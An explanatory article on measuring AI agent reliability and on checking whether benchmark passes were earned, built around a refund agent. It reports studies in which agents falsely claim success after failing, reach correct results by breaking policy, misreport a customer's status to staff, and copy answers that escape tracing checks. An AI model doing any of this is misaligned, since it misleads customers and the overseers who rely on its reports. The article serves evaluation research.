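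To test fault robustness, the researchers simulated timeouts, server errors and other failures in 20% of tool calls. In the paper's pseudocode, however, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, and the successive retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so the agent would see an error in roughly 2% of calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a real outage.

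Environment robustness covers harmless changes in the format of data and tools, such as when a flight time changes from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and the field names lose their underscores. Prompt robustness covers changes in wording like those the retailer's customers make every day. For this test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information.

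### How well an agent's confidence predicts success

The predictability metrics compare an agent's stated confidence with its results. After each run, the researchers gave the model its own conversation history and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely its solution was to be correct. Below, *c* is this rating divided by 100, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Calibration measures whether confidence matches the success rate. The researchers sort *N* results into bins by confidence, and in each bin *b*, with *n*_b results, they compare the average confidence with the share of successes:

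*P*(calibration) = 1 − Σ (*n*_b/*N*) |mean *y* in *b* − mean *c* in *b*|

Discrimination measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. If every success is paired with every failure, discrimination is the share of pairs in which the success has the higher confidence. This share equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and random confidence gives 0.5.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and result, and it reflects both properties. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1, so that higher is better:

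*P*(Brier) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Three refund agents that each succeed on 80% of requests could score very differently (a tie counts as half a pair, as is usual):

| Confidence the agent reports | Calibration | Discrimination | *P*(Brier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% every time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 80% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% when right, 20% when wrong | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

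The second agent has perfect calibration, but the retailer cannot use its confidence to decide which refunds staff should check. With the third agent, the retailer could catch all the errors by sending every low-confidence refund to staff. It would have to ask the agent for its confidence before the payment, whereas the researchers asked after the agent had finished.

Rabanser and colleagues chose self-reported confidence because companies that use commercial models usually cannot see the models' internal probabilities. A second model could estimate confidence instead, but this would take more time and money. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, objects that the wording of the question can change the self-reported number. The results therefore apply to the prompt used, and a different one might produce a better warning signal.

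### Severity, and why it stays out of the average

The last two metrics measure how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm this does. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For customer service, the rules prohibit changes the customer did not ask for, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and exceptions made under pressure. A violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and only the worst one in each task counts. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation. Together they give:

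safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity given a violation)

This follows the usual definition of risk as probability times consequence. A refund agent could score highly on consistency and confidence and still pay a few large sums to the wrong people. Averaging safety with the other scores would almost hide these payments, so Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

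Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of tasks has a risk of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, the same as one that commits the most severe kind in 1% of tasks (0.01 × 1). Both score 0.99, but at the retailer's volume the first causes 400 minor violations a day and the second causes 100 severe ones. The retailer should count severe violations separately and estimate their financial cost.

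### What the experiment found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested each model on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, injected faults and changed formats.

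The overall reliability score is the average of three dimensions: consistency, robustness and predictability, with *P*(Brier) standing for predictability. Over about 24 months of releases, it rose only slightly on GAIA and moderately on τ-bench, while accuracy (the pass rate) rose steeply on both. The tracker's figures for the oldest and newest models, averaged over the two benchmarks, show which parts changed:

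| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| *P*(Brier) | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Both are fast, inexpensive models, but they come from different companies, so the table illustrates the trend but does not estimate it. Calibration and compliance improved greatly, while consistency barely changed and discrimination stayed close to chance.

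Gemini 3.5 Flash's outcome consistency of 0.84 on GAIA means that between 17% and 25% of the tasks had both successes and failures across five runs. The range depends on how the runs split, since a task that splits four to one contributes 0.36 to the score and one that splits three to two contributes 0.04. If an agent handled refund requests this consistently, up to a quarter of them could get a different answer on another attempt.

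Discrimination depended heavily on the benchmark. The paper reports that it generally improved on τ-bench and stagnated or worsened on GAIA. Google's models, whose scores appear in Princeton's *Provider* listing, declined on both:

| | GAIA | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 0.75 | 0.67 |
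| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.72 | 0.57 |

For most models, handing over the cases in which the agent had least confidence improved accuracy on τ-bench no more than handing over cases at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 showed a modest benefit. The retailer should therefore test an agent's confidence on its own customers' requests before using it to decide which refunds skip approval.

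Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and format changes, but prompt wording still affected their results. Average prompt robustness on the tracker ranges from 0.76 to 0.96, and rewording reduced some models' accuracy much more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's small set of tools limits the damage from a misreading, while misreading a GAIA question can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

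The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model. This is the study's most direct evidence for the retailer, whose agent mainly calculates and proposes refunds.

The final version of the paper added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and the general pattern stayed the same. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 had an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *Agent* listing, so a good score on one kind of work is weak evidence of a good score on another. The tracker still covers the same 15 agents and has no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or any other model released after Gemini 3.5 Flash.

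### What the scores reward

An agent that fails every task has perfect outcome consistency. In Princeton's *Benchmark* listing for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku succeeded in 12.9% of runs and scored 0.84 for consistency, the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash, which succeeded in 79.2%. Rabanser and colleagues want reliability read alongside accuracy, and they argue that a fixed set of failures is easier to manage than random ones. This argument works well for an agent like A in the earlier example, but consistency is no reason to deploy a poor agent.

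The paper reports that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggests that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. The formula may also explain part of this finding, because smaller models fail more often and consistent failure raises their consistency score.

The predictability metric *P*(Brier) depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. For example, an agent that always reports 100% confidence has a *P*(Brier) exactly equal to its accuracy. The PREreview reviewer recommends checking whether the metrics are correlated. Across the tracker's 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and *P*(Brier) is 0.93. *P*(Brier) accounts for about four-fifths of the gain in overall reliability between Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so much of that gain may simply reflect higher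 accuracy.

The paper acknowledges that weighting the three dimensions equally is a choice. Outcome consistency is one of three parts of one dimension, so it counts for a ninth of the overall score, while *P*(Brier) counts for a third. Two agents on the tracker, with accuracies of 27.6% and 46.7%, both have an overall score of 0.76. The more accurate agent would lead if predictability counted double, and the less accurate one would lead if robustness did. A retailer should look at the separate metrics and ignore small differences in the overall score.

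The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends partly on the scale. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, already has a reliability score of 0.69, which leaves little room to rise. From the oldest model to the newest, the failure rate fell by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the distance from a perfect reliability score fell by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Measured this way, reliability still improved less than accuracy, but the gap is smaller than in the raw scores.

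Varied trajectories may be harmless. The refund agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the order, but it must verify the customer's identity before it opens the account. Checking that rule directly is more useful to the retailer than a similarity score for the whole sequence. Rabanser and colleagues reply that similar trajectories make audits easier and that users can leave this metric out where variety does no harm. They give the same answer to the broader objection that consistency is not always desirable. For example, users of a brainstorming tool, which should produce different ideas each time, can weight or exclude the metrics accordingly.

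Two benchmarks, each with one harness, cover little of what agents do. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of roughly 7 points as an estimate of accuracy on similar requests, so the scores cannot rank the leading models. The paper acknowledges that other harnesses could produce different profiles, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

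Another weakness of the safety scores is that GPT-4o judged both the violations and their severity. The PREreview reviewer points out that the paper does not establish how reliable this judge is. Converting its ratings into the final score also makes harm look milder. In the judge's instructions, a rating of 6 to 8 out of 10 is "high", with exposure of personal data as an example, but in the final score the same rating counts as medium, with a weight of 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues accept that model judges are a limitation and plan to add human-validated measures.

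### Whether more capable agents make reliability redundant

Developers need to improve more than accuracy unless their agents never fail. Two agents can fail equally often and still differ in whether a company can anticipate the failures. High accuracy on a benchmark can also hide a sharp drop when users phrase their requests differently. An agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept that accuracy would be enough at 100%, but they note that models are far from that level on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests.

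The essay estimates that an autonomous agent in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the other properties stopped mattering, and it expresses doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. For the retailer, that range means between ten wrong decisions a day and one every ten days. The essay also acknowledges that a straight-line projection of the authors' own results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. It rejects this projection on the expectation that the step from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, which it says only time can test.

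The objection is right about outcome consistency at high accuracy. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, the score cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% and 0.96 at 99%. Any two agents above 99% accuracy will therefore have nearly the same score. Their mistakes can still differ in severity. At 99.9% accuracy, one refund agent might make ten $20 mistakes a day while another makes ten $2,000 mistakes.

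## Whether a recorded pass was earned

Every measure so far, from the pass rate to outcome consistency, relies on a grader's decision that a run passed or failed. Many graders check only the end state, such as the final contents of a database or the files an agent leaves behind. For the refund agent, this kind of grading could mislead the retailer in four ways:

- The agent enters the right amount without working it out. A customer writes that the shop owes her $38, and the agent copies the figure. It happens to be correct, so the run passes, but the agent would also have copied a wrong figure.
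- The agent reaches the right result by breaking a rule. It refunds the right amount to the right customer but never verifies her identity.
- The agent reports something it did not do. It tells the customer that her refund is on its way but never submits it. The grader fails the run, but it gives the same zero to an agent that admits it could not submit the refund.
- The agent does good work and fails. The policy lets customers choose store credit, and the agent issues it at the customer's request, but the reference answer expects a refund to her card.

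The first two cases are false passes. The third is graded correctly, but the grade doesn't distinguish a failure the customer knows about from one she doesn't. The last is a false fail.

### Correct results that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state that an agent reaches by violating procedure. They ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task. GPT-5 then acted as a model judge and answered six yes-or-no questions about each run. Four concerned integrity: whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it did what it said it had done, and whether it reported data accurately. The other two asked whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. A pass counts only if all six answers are yes,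 so the stricter score is a product of zeros and ones:

*U*′ = *U* × *I*₁ × *I*₂ × … × *I*₆

*U* is the benchmark's own result and each *I* is one of the six answers.

| | Retail: pass rate | Retail: after the six checks | Passes lost | Airline: pass rate | Airline: after the six checks | Passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
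| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral has a higher pass rate than Kimi, but a lower one after the six checks are applied. GPT-5's pass^4 on these tasks drops from 58% to 24%.

In one airline run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but then transferred her to staff with a summary that called her a Gold member. The run passed because the database was unchanged, as the reference required. Such a mistake would undermine the retailer's approval step, because staff who approve refunds rely partly on what the agent tells them.

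Cao and colleagues read all 131 passes on airline tasks that the judge had flagged and upheld about 94% of the flags. This shows that few of the flags were wrong, but not how many violations the judge missed.

The range of 27% to 78% depends heavily on what counts as a violation. Kimi told one customer that a basic economy ticket could not be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades. That omission disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised payment would. The paper acknowledges that its rule ignores severity and suggests weighting violations by risk.

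Some of the violations may also point to errors in the benchmark. One of Mistral's passing runs changed a destination airport, which the policy forbids. A run normally passes only if its final database matches the reference, so the reference answer may contain the same forbidden change.

### Agents that report success after failing

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim to have completed tasks that they failed. The study used 9,876 published runs by eight models on τ²-bench, of which 1,730 failed. Advani classified the failed runs by the wording of the agent's closing message, counting a run as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been processed" and no admission of failure or handover to staff.

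| Domain | Failed runs | Claimed success | Admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

About one in ten of all 4,029 retail runs ended with a false claim of success. If the refund agent made false claims at the same rate, the retailer would mislead about 1,000 customers a day. The share of failed runs that ended with a false claim ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

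In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also check and change settings, which may explain why false claims were so rare. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since there was only one domain of this kind and it produced only 15 false successes.

The sorting method could exaggerate the problem because it is based on the closing message, while the grade covers the whole task. An agent that truthfully reports one refund but forgets a second therefore counts as a false success. Advani checked 200 labels by hand and agreed with 91.5% of them, which suggests that such cases are a minority.

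A second dataset, from a test called AppWorld of agents that use personal apps, avoids the problem of wording because some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Agents recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out agent designs that always record success.

Newer studies of coding agents found the same kind of error. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build and improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their recorded actions. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. An agent's admission of failure therefore seems more reliable than its claim of success.

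Many false claims follow real work that stops short of the goal. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged its changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code to the wrong branch and reported that it was done. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, but it did not test this explanation.

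Advani also compared ways to find false successes. When each method could send 10% of runs to a person, the best model judge found 13% of the false successes and a simple classifier based on word frequencies found 72%. Half of the classifier's alarms were false, and it needs new examples for each type of work. The retailer can check more directly by comparing the agent's claim with the system's records, which Advani also recommends where the stakes are high. If the agent writes that it has submitted a refund, software can check whether the submission exists before the message goes to the customer.

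### Four checks on each recorded pass

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, combine several of these concerns in one procedure. They applied it to five agents on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. The procedure leaves the original score unchanged and adds four checks:

1. Re-grading: the researchers run the benchmark's own grading code again on the saved output. The recorded pass stands only if the result is again a full pass.
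2. Tracing: software searches the trajectory for the origin of each value in the answer. A value that appears in the output of a command the agent ran counts as computed. A value copied from the instructions fails if the task required a calculation. If a correct value has no visible origin, a model judge votes three times on whether the agent made it up, and a majority is needed to fail the run.
3. Checking the claim: text matching determines whether the agent's last message claims success, and the researchers compare this with the re-graded result. Using the re-graded result keeps an error in the original grade from making an honest agent look dishonest. A judge then assesses each false claim, and only those with a concrete defect behind them count.
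4. Repeating: the agent attempts the task five times, and all five scores have to fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Runs that fail because of the infrastructure do not count.

GPT-5.6 Sol received full marks on a task about annotating genetic variants. Re-grading confirmed the pass, and the agent's claim of success matched the result. But tracing showed that the agent had copied the answer from the instructions, although the task required computing it. The agent passed three of five repeats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a task on pricing stock options with all 60 answer values traceable, and it passed all five repeats.

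The researchers then applied the same checks to public leaderboard runs by five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. A pass can fail more than one check, so the failures below outnumber the rejected passes.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed re-grading | 34 | 24 |
| Failed tracing | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the claim check | 7 | 12 |
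| Failed the repeats | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

### How strict the joint criterion is

Some passes on Agents' Last Exam failed a check because evidence was missing, so it would be wrong to conclude that 77% of the passes were undeserved. In 11 of the 34 re-grading failures, the researchers could not confirm the result offline. Nine of the 31 tracing failures had no verdict, mostly because the agent had left no values to trace. Among the passes whose grader could be re-run, 19 of 74 (25.7%) clear all four checks.

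The other 23 re-grading failures are harder to interpret because the offline copy of the test environment may differ from the original. Sediqin and colleagues show that the grading code gives the same answer when they run it five times on the same output, but this does not rule out such differences. On Terminal-Bench, all 16 disagreements were recorded passes that failed on re-grading. A file or program missing from the offline copy could produce this one-sided pattern.

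The repeats measure how consistently an agent solves a task, not whether a particular pass was earned. An agent that honestly solves a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of passing all five runs (pass^5), so it would often fail this check even when its recorded pass was earned. Some of the unstable passes were on tasks that the agent solved much less reliably than that. Claude Opus 5.5 had 13 unstable passes on Terminal-Bench, and it solved those tasks in about 2.7 of five runs on average.

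Applying the checks in sequence shows how much each one adds:

| Passes remaining after | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra checks | 84 | 180 |
| Re-grading | 50 | 156 |
| Re-grading and repeats | 34 | 90 |
| All four checks | 19 | 76 |

Repeats account for most of the loss on Terminal-Bench, so the 42.2% largely measures repeatability. On Agents' Last Exam, re-grading removes the most passes, and tracing removes another 15 that neither re-grading nor repeats remove.

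The claim check removes no passes beyond those already removed by re-grading, because the study's formula counts a claim of success as false only if re-grading shows a failure. The check is more informative about failed runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed success in 63% of the runs that failed re-grading, compared with 25% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Tracing rarely flags a pass wrongly, but it is easy to evade. The researchers examined all 63 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol that tracing had marked as unearned, and they agreed with every one. They also planted correct answers in runs that had passed the check. Tracing flagged 36 of the 38 planted answers with no visible origin, but only two of the 45 that a script had printed. A refund agent could therefore pass by writing a guessed amount into a short program and printing it.

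The criterion can also be too lenient. The repeats only have to agree with one another, so five failures count as stable. One of the 19 trusted passes, and the only one for Gemini 3.6 Flash, was a run that had a recorded pass but failed all five repeats.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 33% for the result on Agents' Last Exam. That interval treats the 84 passes as independent, but they come from five agents working on the same 50 tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. With three newer agents included, the share was 21.8% of 133 passes. It seems safe to conclude that most recorded passes on this benchmark fail at least one check, but the results don't support ranking the agents.

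### Good work that fails a faulty test

Wrong reference answers and badly written tests can make a good agent look worse than it is. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports errors such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks (48%). That figure covers the whole airline set, not a sample, and does not apply to the retail tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy for all agents and markedly improved calibration, but it did not reliably improve consistency or robustness. Faulty tasks can make a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of 100 tasks and solves 90 of them. If the reference answers are wrong for 20 of the tasks it solved, its recorded pass rate is 70%, which is 20 points below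 its stated confidence.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has similar faults. Baker's *Passing tests are not enough* (2026) summarises the objections in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) as contamination (models had already seen some of the problems in training) and poor test design. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of the problems OpenAI audited had tests that reject correct solutions.

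That percentage applies to the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that OpenAI chose because models often failed them. Faulty tests make models fail, so this group should have a higher share of faulty problems than the rest. About 82 of the 138 were faulty, so at least 16% of the full 500 are. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In an audit published in July 2026, OpenAI found related faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces them to the way both benchmarks reuse material from public software projects. Developers write tests to confirm one change, often after a long discussion that is missing from the problem description, so a test may require a detail of the original solution that the agent was not asked to reproduce. The retailer could make the same mistake if it turned old support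 tickets into tasks and treated what staff did at the time as the only right answer.

### Passing code that maintainers would reject

Work can also pass tests even though its users would reject it. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 code changes. Five AI models had written these changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Of the changes, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

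The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. This adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally inconsistent about human and AI code.

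After the adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points. METR's published intervals don't account for this uncertainty.

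Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. They rejected others for the more serious reason that the change did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. When METR also counted changes that maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the scores were still about half those from the automated tests.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The review conditions were also artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. The study found weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly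 than test scores, but this trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had led the field at release.

METR found little sign of the fault that OpenAI reported, which was that tests rejected correct solutions. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI selected problems that models often failed and judged the tests, while METR judged particular solutions. An overly strict test can reject a solution that is also wrong for other reasons. With only 27 problems, the true rate of wrongly rejected solutions could also be several times the 4% that METR observed.

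The retailer's engineers could run a similar review by asking the staff who approve refunds to judge a sample of test runs that passed, without telling them how the grader had scored the runs. The share that staff reject would show how much the test's standard differs from the one the retailer applies in practice.

### When to check the procedure

Checking the procedure is useful when skipping a step can put somebody at risk even if the result is right. For example, skipping a customer's identity check does no harm until somebody impersonates a customer. Checking the procedure also helps when staff will act on the agent's account of a case, and when the outcome will not be known for weeks.

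Problems begin when a grader accepts only one way of handling a task. In an airline run that Cao and colleagues describe, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking, which the policy allowed, and she accepted. The benchmark required an unchanged database, so the run would have failed if GPT-5 had made the booking. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the booking, before GPT-5 could make it. Earlier in the run, GPT-5 had tried to transfer her to staff after she told it not to, which the database check could not detect.

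Tracing values has a similar weakness. A model can subtract a $6 return fee from a $44 purchase in its own text and type the correct refund of $38 without running any code. Sediqin and colleagues therefore accept direct answers where the task permits them. For payments, the retailer could still reasonably require the amount to come from its pricing function, since a typed figure is hard to audit.

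The engineers should therefore write rules for the few steps that matter, such as verifying the customer before opening her account, and leave the rest to the agent. A refund run could also fail if the agent submits a refund without the customer's confirmation or reports a refund it never submitted. When a run follows these rules but still fails on its end state, a person should check whether the policy allows what the agent did before counting it as a mistake.

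## Errors of model judges and human reviewers

Code can check whether the refund agent submitted a refund, but not whether it explained a refusal correctly. For questions like this, the retailer needs a model judge or a human reviewer, and both make mistakes. Medical tests also give wrong results, and the methods doctors use to measure and correct those errors also work for model judges and human reviewers.

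### Two error rates

Suppose experts grade a random sample of 300 of the agent's runs, and a model judge grades the same runs separately:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say good | 245 | 5 | 250 |
| Experts say bad | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 270 | 30 | 300 |

Sensitivity is the share of good runs that the judge passes, here 245/250 or 0.98. Specificity is the share of bad runs that the judge fails, here 25/50 or 0.50. (Studies that look for faults often count a fault as the positive result, which swaps the two names.)

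The judge agrees with the experts on 270 runs, or 90%, but a judge that passed every run would agree with them 83% of the time and catch no bad runs. Agreement is even less useful for evaluating a judge as the agent improves. If 95% of runs were good, this judge would agree with the experts 95.6% of the time, and one that passed every run would agree 95%.

Youden's *J* corrects for this:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

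*J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality, however many runs it passes. The judge in the example scores 0.48. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing judges by *J* or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges identically. They advise against Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure of agreement, because it depends on the share of good runs. With the error rates above, kappa is 0.57 when 83% of runs are good and 0.28 when 99% are.

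If a judge's error rates stay the same across agents, *J* is also the number that multiplies the true difference between them to give the measured one. When *J* is 0.48, a true improvement of 5 points appears as 2.4 points. *J* weights both kinds of error equally, so a retailer that loses more from a false pass than from a false fail should look at the two rates separately.

### Correcting a judged pass rate

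Let θ be the true share of good runs, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The judge passes a share *q*₁ of the good runs and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so the judged pass rate is:

*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)θ + (1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was developed for disease screening:

θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

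Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct a model judge's raw score for the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.50, a judged success rate of 90% means a true rate of 0.40/0.48, or about 83%. With these error rates, the raw score is too high for any agent whose true rate is below about 96% and too low for any agent above that.

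Now suppose the engineers write a new prompt that makes the agent's failures sound more convincing. The agent still succeeds on 83% of requests, but the judge's specificity falls to 0.30. The judged rate becomes 0.98 × 0.833 + 0.70 × 0.167, or about 93%, so the score rises by 3 points even though the agent has not improved. Correcting the new score with the old specificity increases the apparent gain to 7 points, with an estimated true rate of 90%, because the formula divides the error by *J*. The experts therefore have to label runs from the new version too.

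*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's grades made a wrong ranking worse. On the biology questions of an exam-style benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but raw grades from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the grades with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The shared rates were wrong because the judge's *J* differed between the models, at 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Estimating separate rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Fiedler advises teams to report both error rates for each model they compare, with intervals, and to make weaker claims when *J* is low.

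### How many expert labels are enough

The retailer's 300 labels include only 50 bad runs, so the true specificity could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. To estimate a specificity near 50% to within 10 points, the experts need to label about 96 bad runs. That takes a random sample of about 580 runs if one run in six is bad, and about 9,600 if one in a hundred is.

Experts would find bad runs faster by labelling only the runs that the judge fails, but none of those bad runs would be false passes. Finding false passes means reading runs that the judge passed, which is slow. If 1% of runs are bad and the judge's specificity is 0.50, the experts would read about 200 passed runs for each bad one they found.

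The engineers can also take bad runs from customer complaints or from test tasks where code has already detected a failure. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten good runs and ten bad runs, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. In the retailer's case, under their rule, about a third of the labels would go to bad runs. The specificity measured on the collected failures applies to live traffic only if they are about as hard to spot as the failures that occur in use.

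Uncertainty in the error rates carries over to the corrected score. If the judge grades *n* runs and the experts label *m*₁ good and *m*₀ bad ones, the variance is approximately:

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Suppose the judge grades 10,000 further runs and passes 90% of them. If the retailer ignores the judge's errors, its 95% interval is 89.4% to 90.6%, which excludes the true value. The corrected interval is about 78% to 89%. Having the judge grade more runs would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 300 labels.

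The experts' labels alone would give a narrower interval, from about 79% to 88%. Lee and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with human labels alone, using seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. None of the judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to do better, though one was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

### Combining labels with judged runs

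Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same labels. Instead of estimating two error rates, it measures how far the judge's average is from the experts' average on the labelled runs, and subtracts the difference from the judged score:

θ(PPI) = judged pass rate − average of (judge's grade − expert's grade)

On the 300 labelled runs, the judge passed 90% and the experts passed 83.3%, so the judge's pass rate was 6.7 points too high. Subtracting this from the judge's 90% pass rate on the 10,000 other runs gives a corrected rate of 83.3%.

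A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. If the judge's verdicts are worthless, the weight falls to about zero and the estimate relies on the experts' labels alone. For the retailer's numbers, the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give these results:

| Method | Standard error |
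|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.0 points |
| Expert labels alone | 2.2 points |
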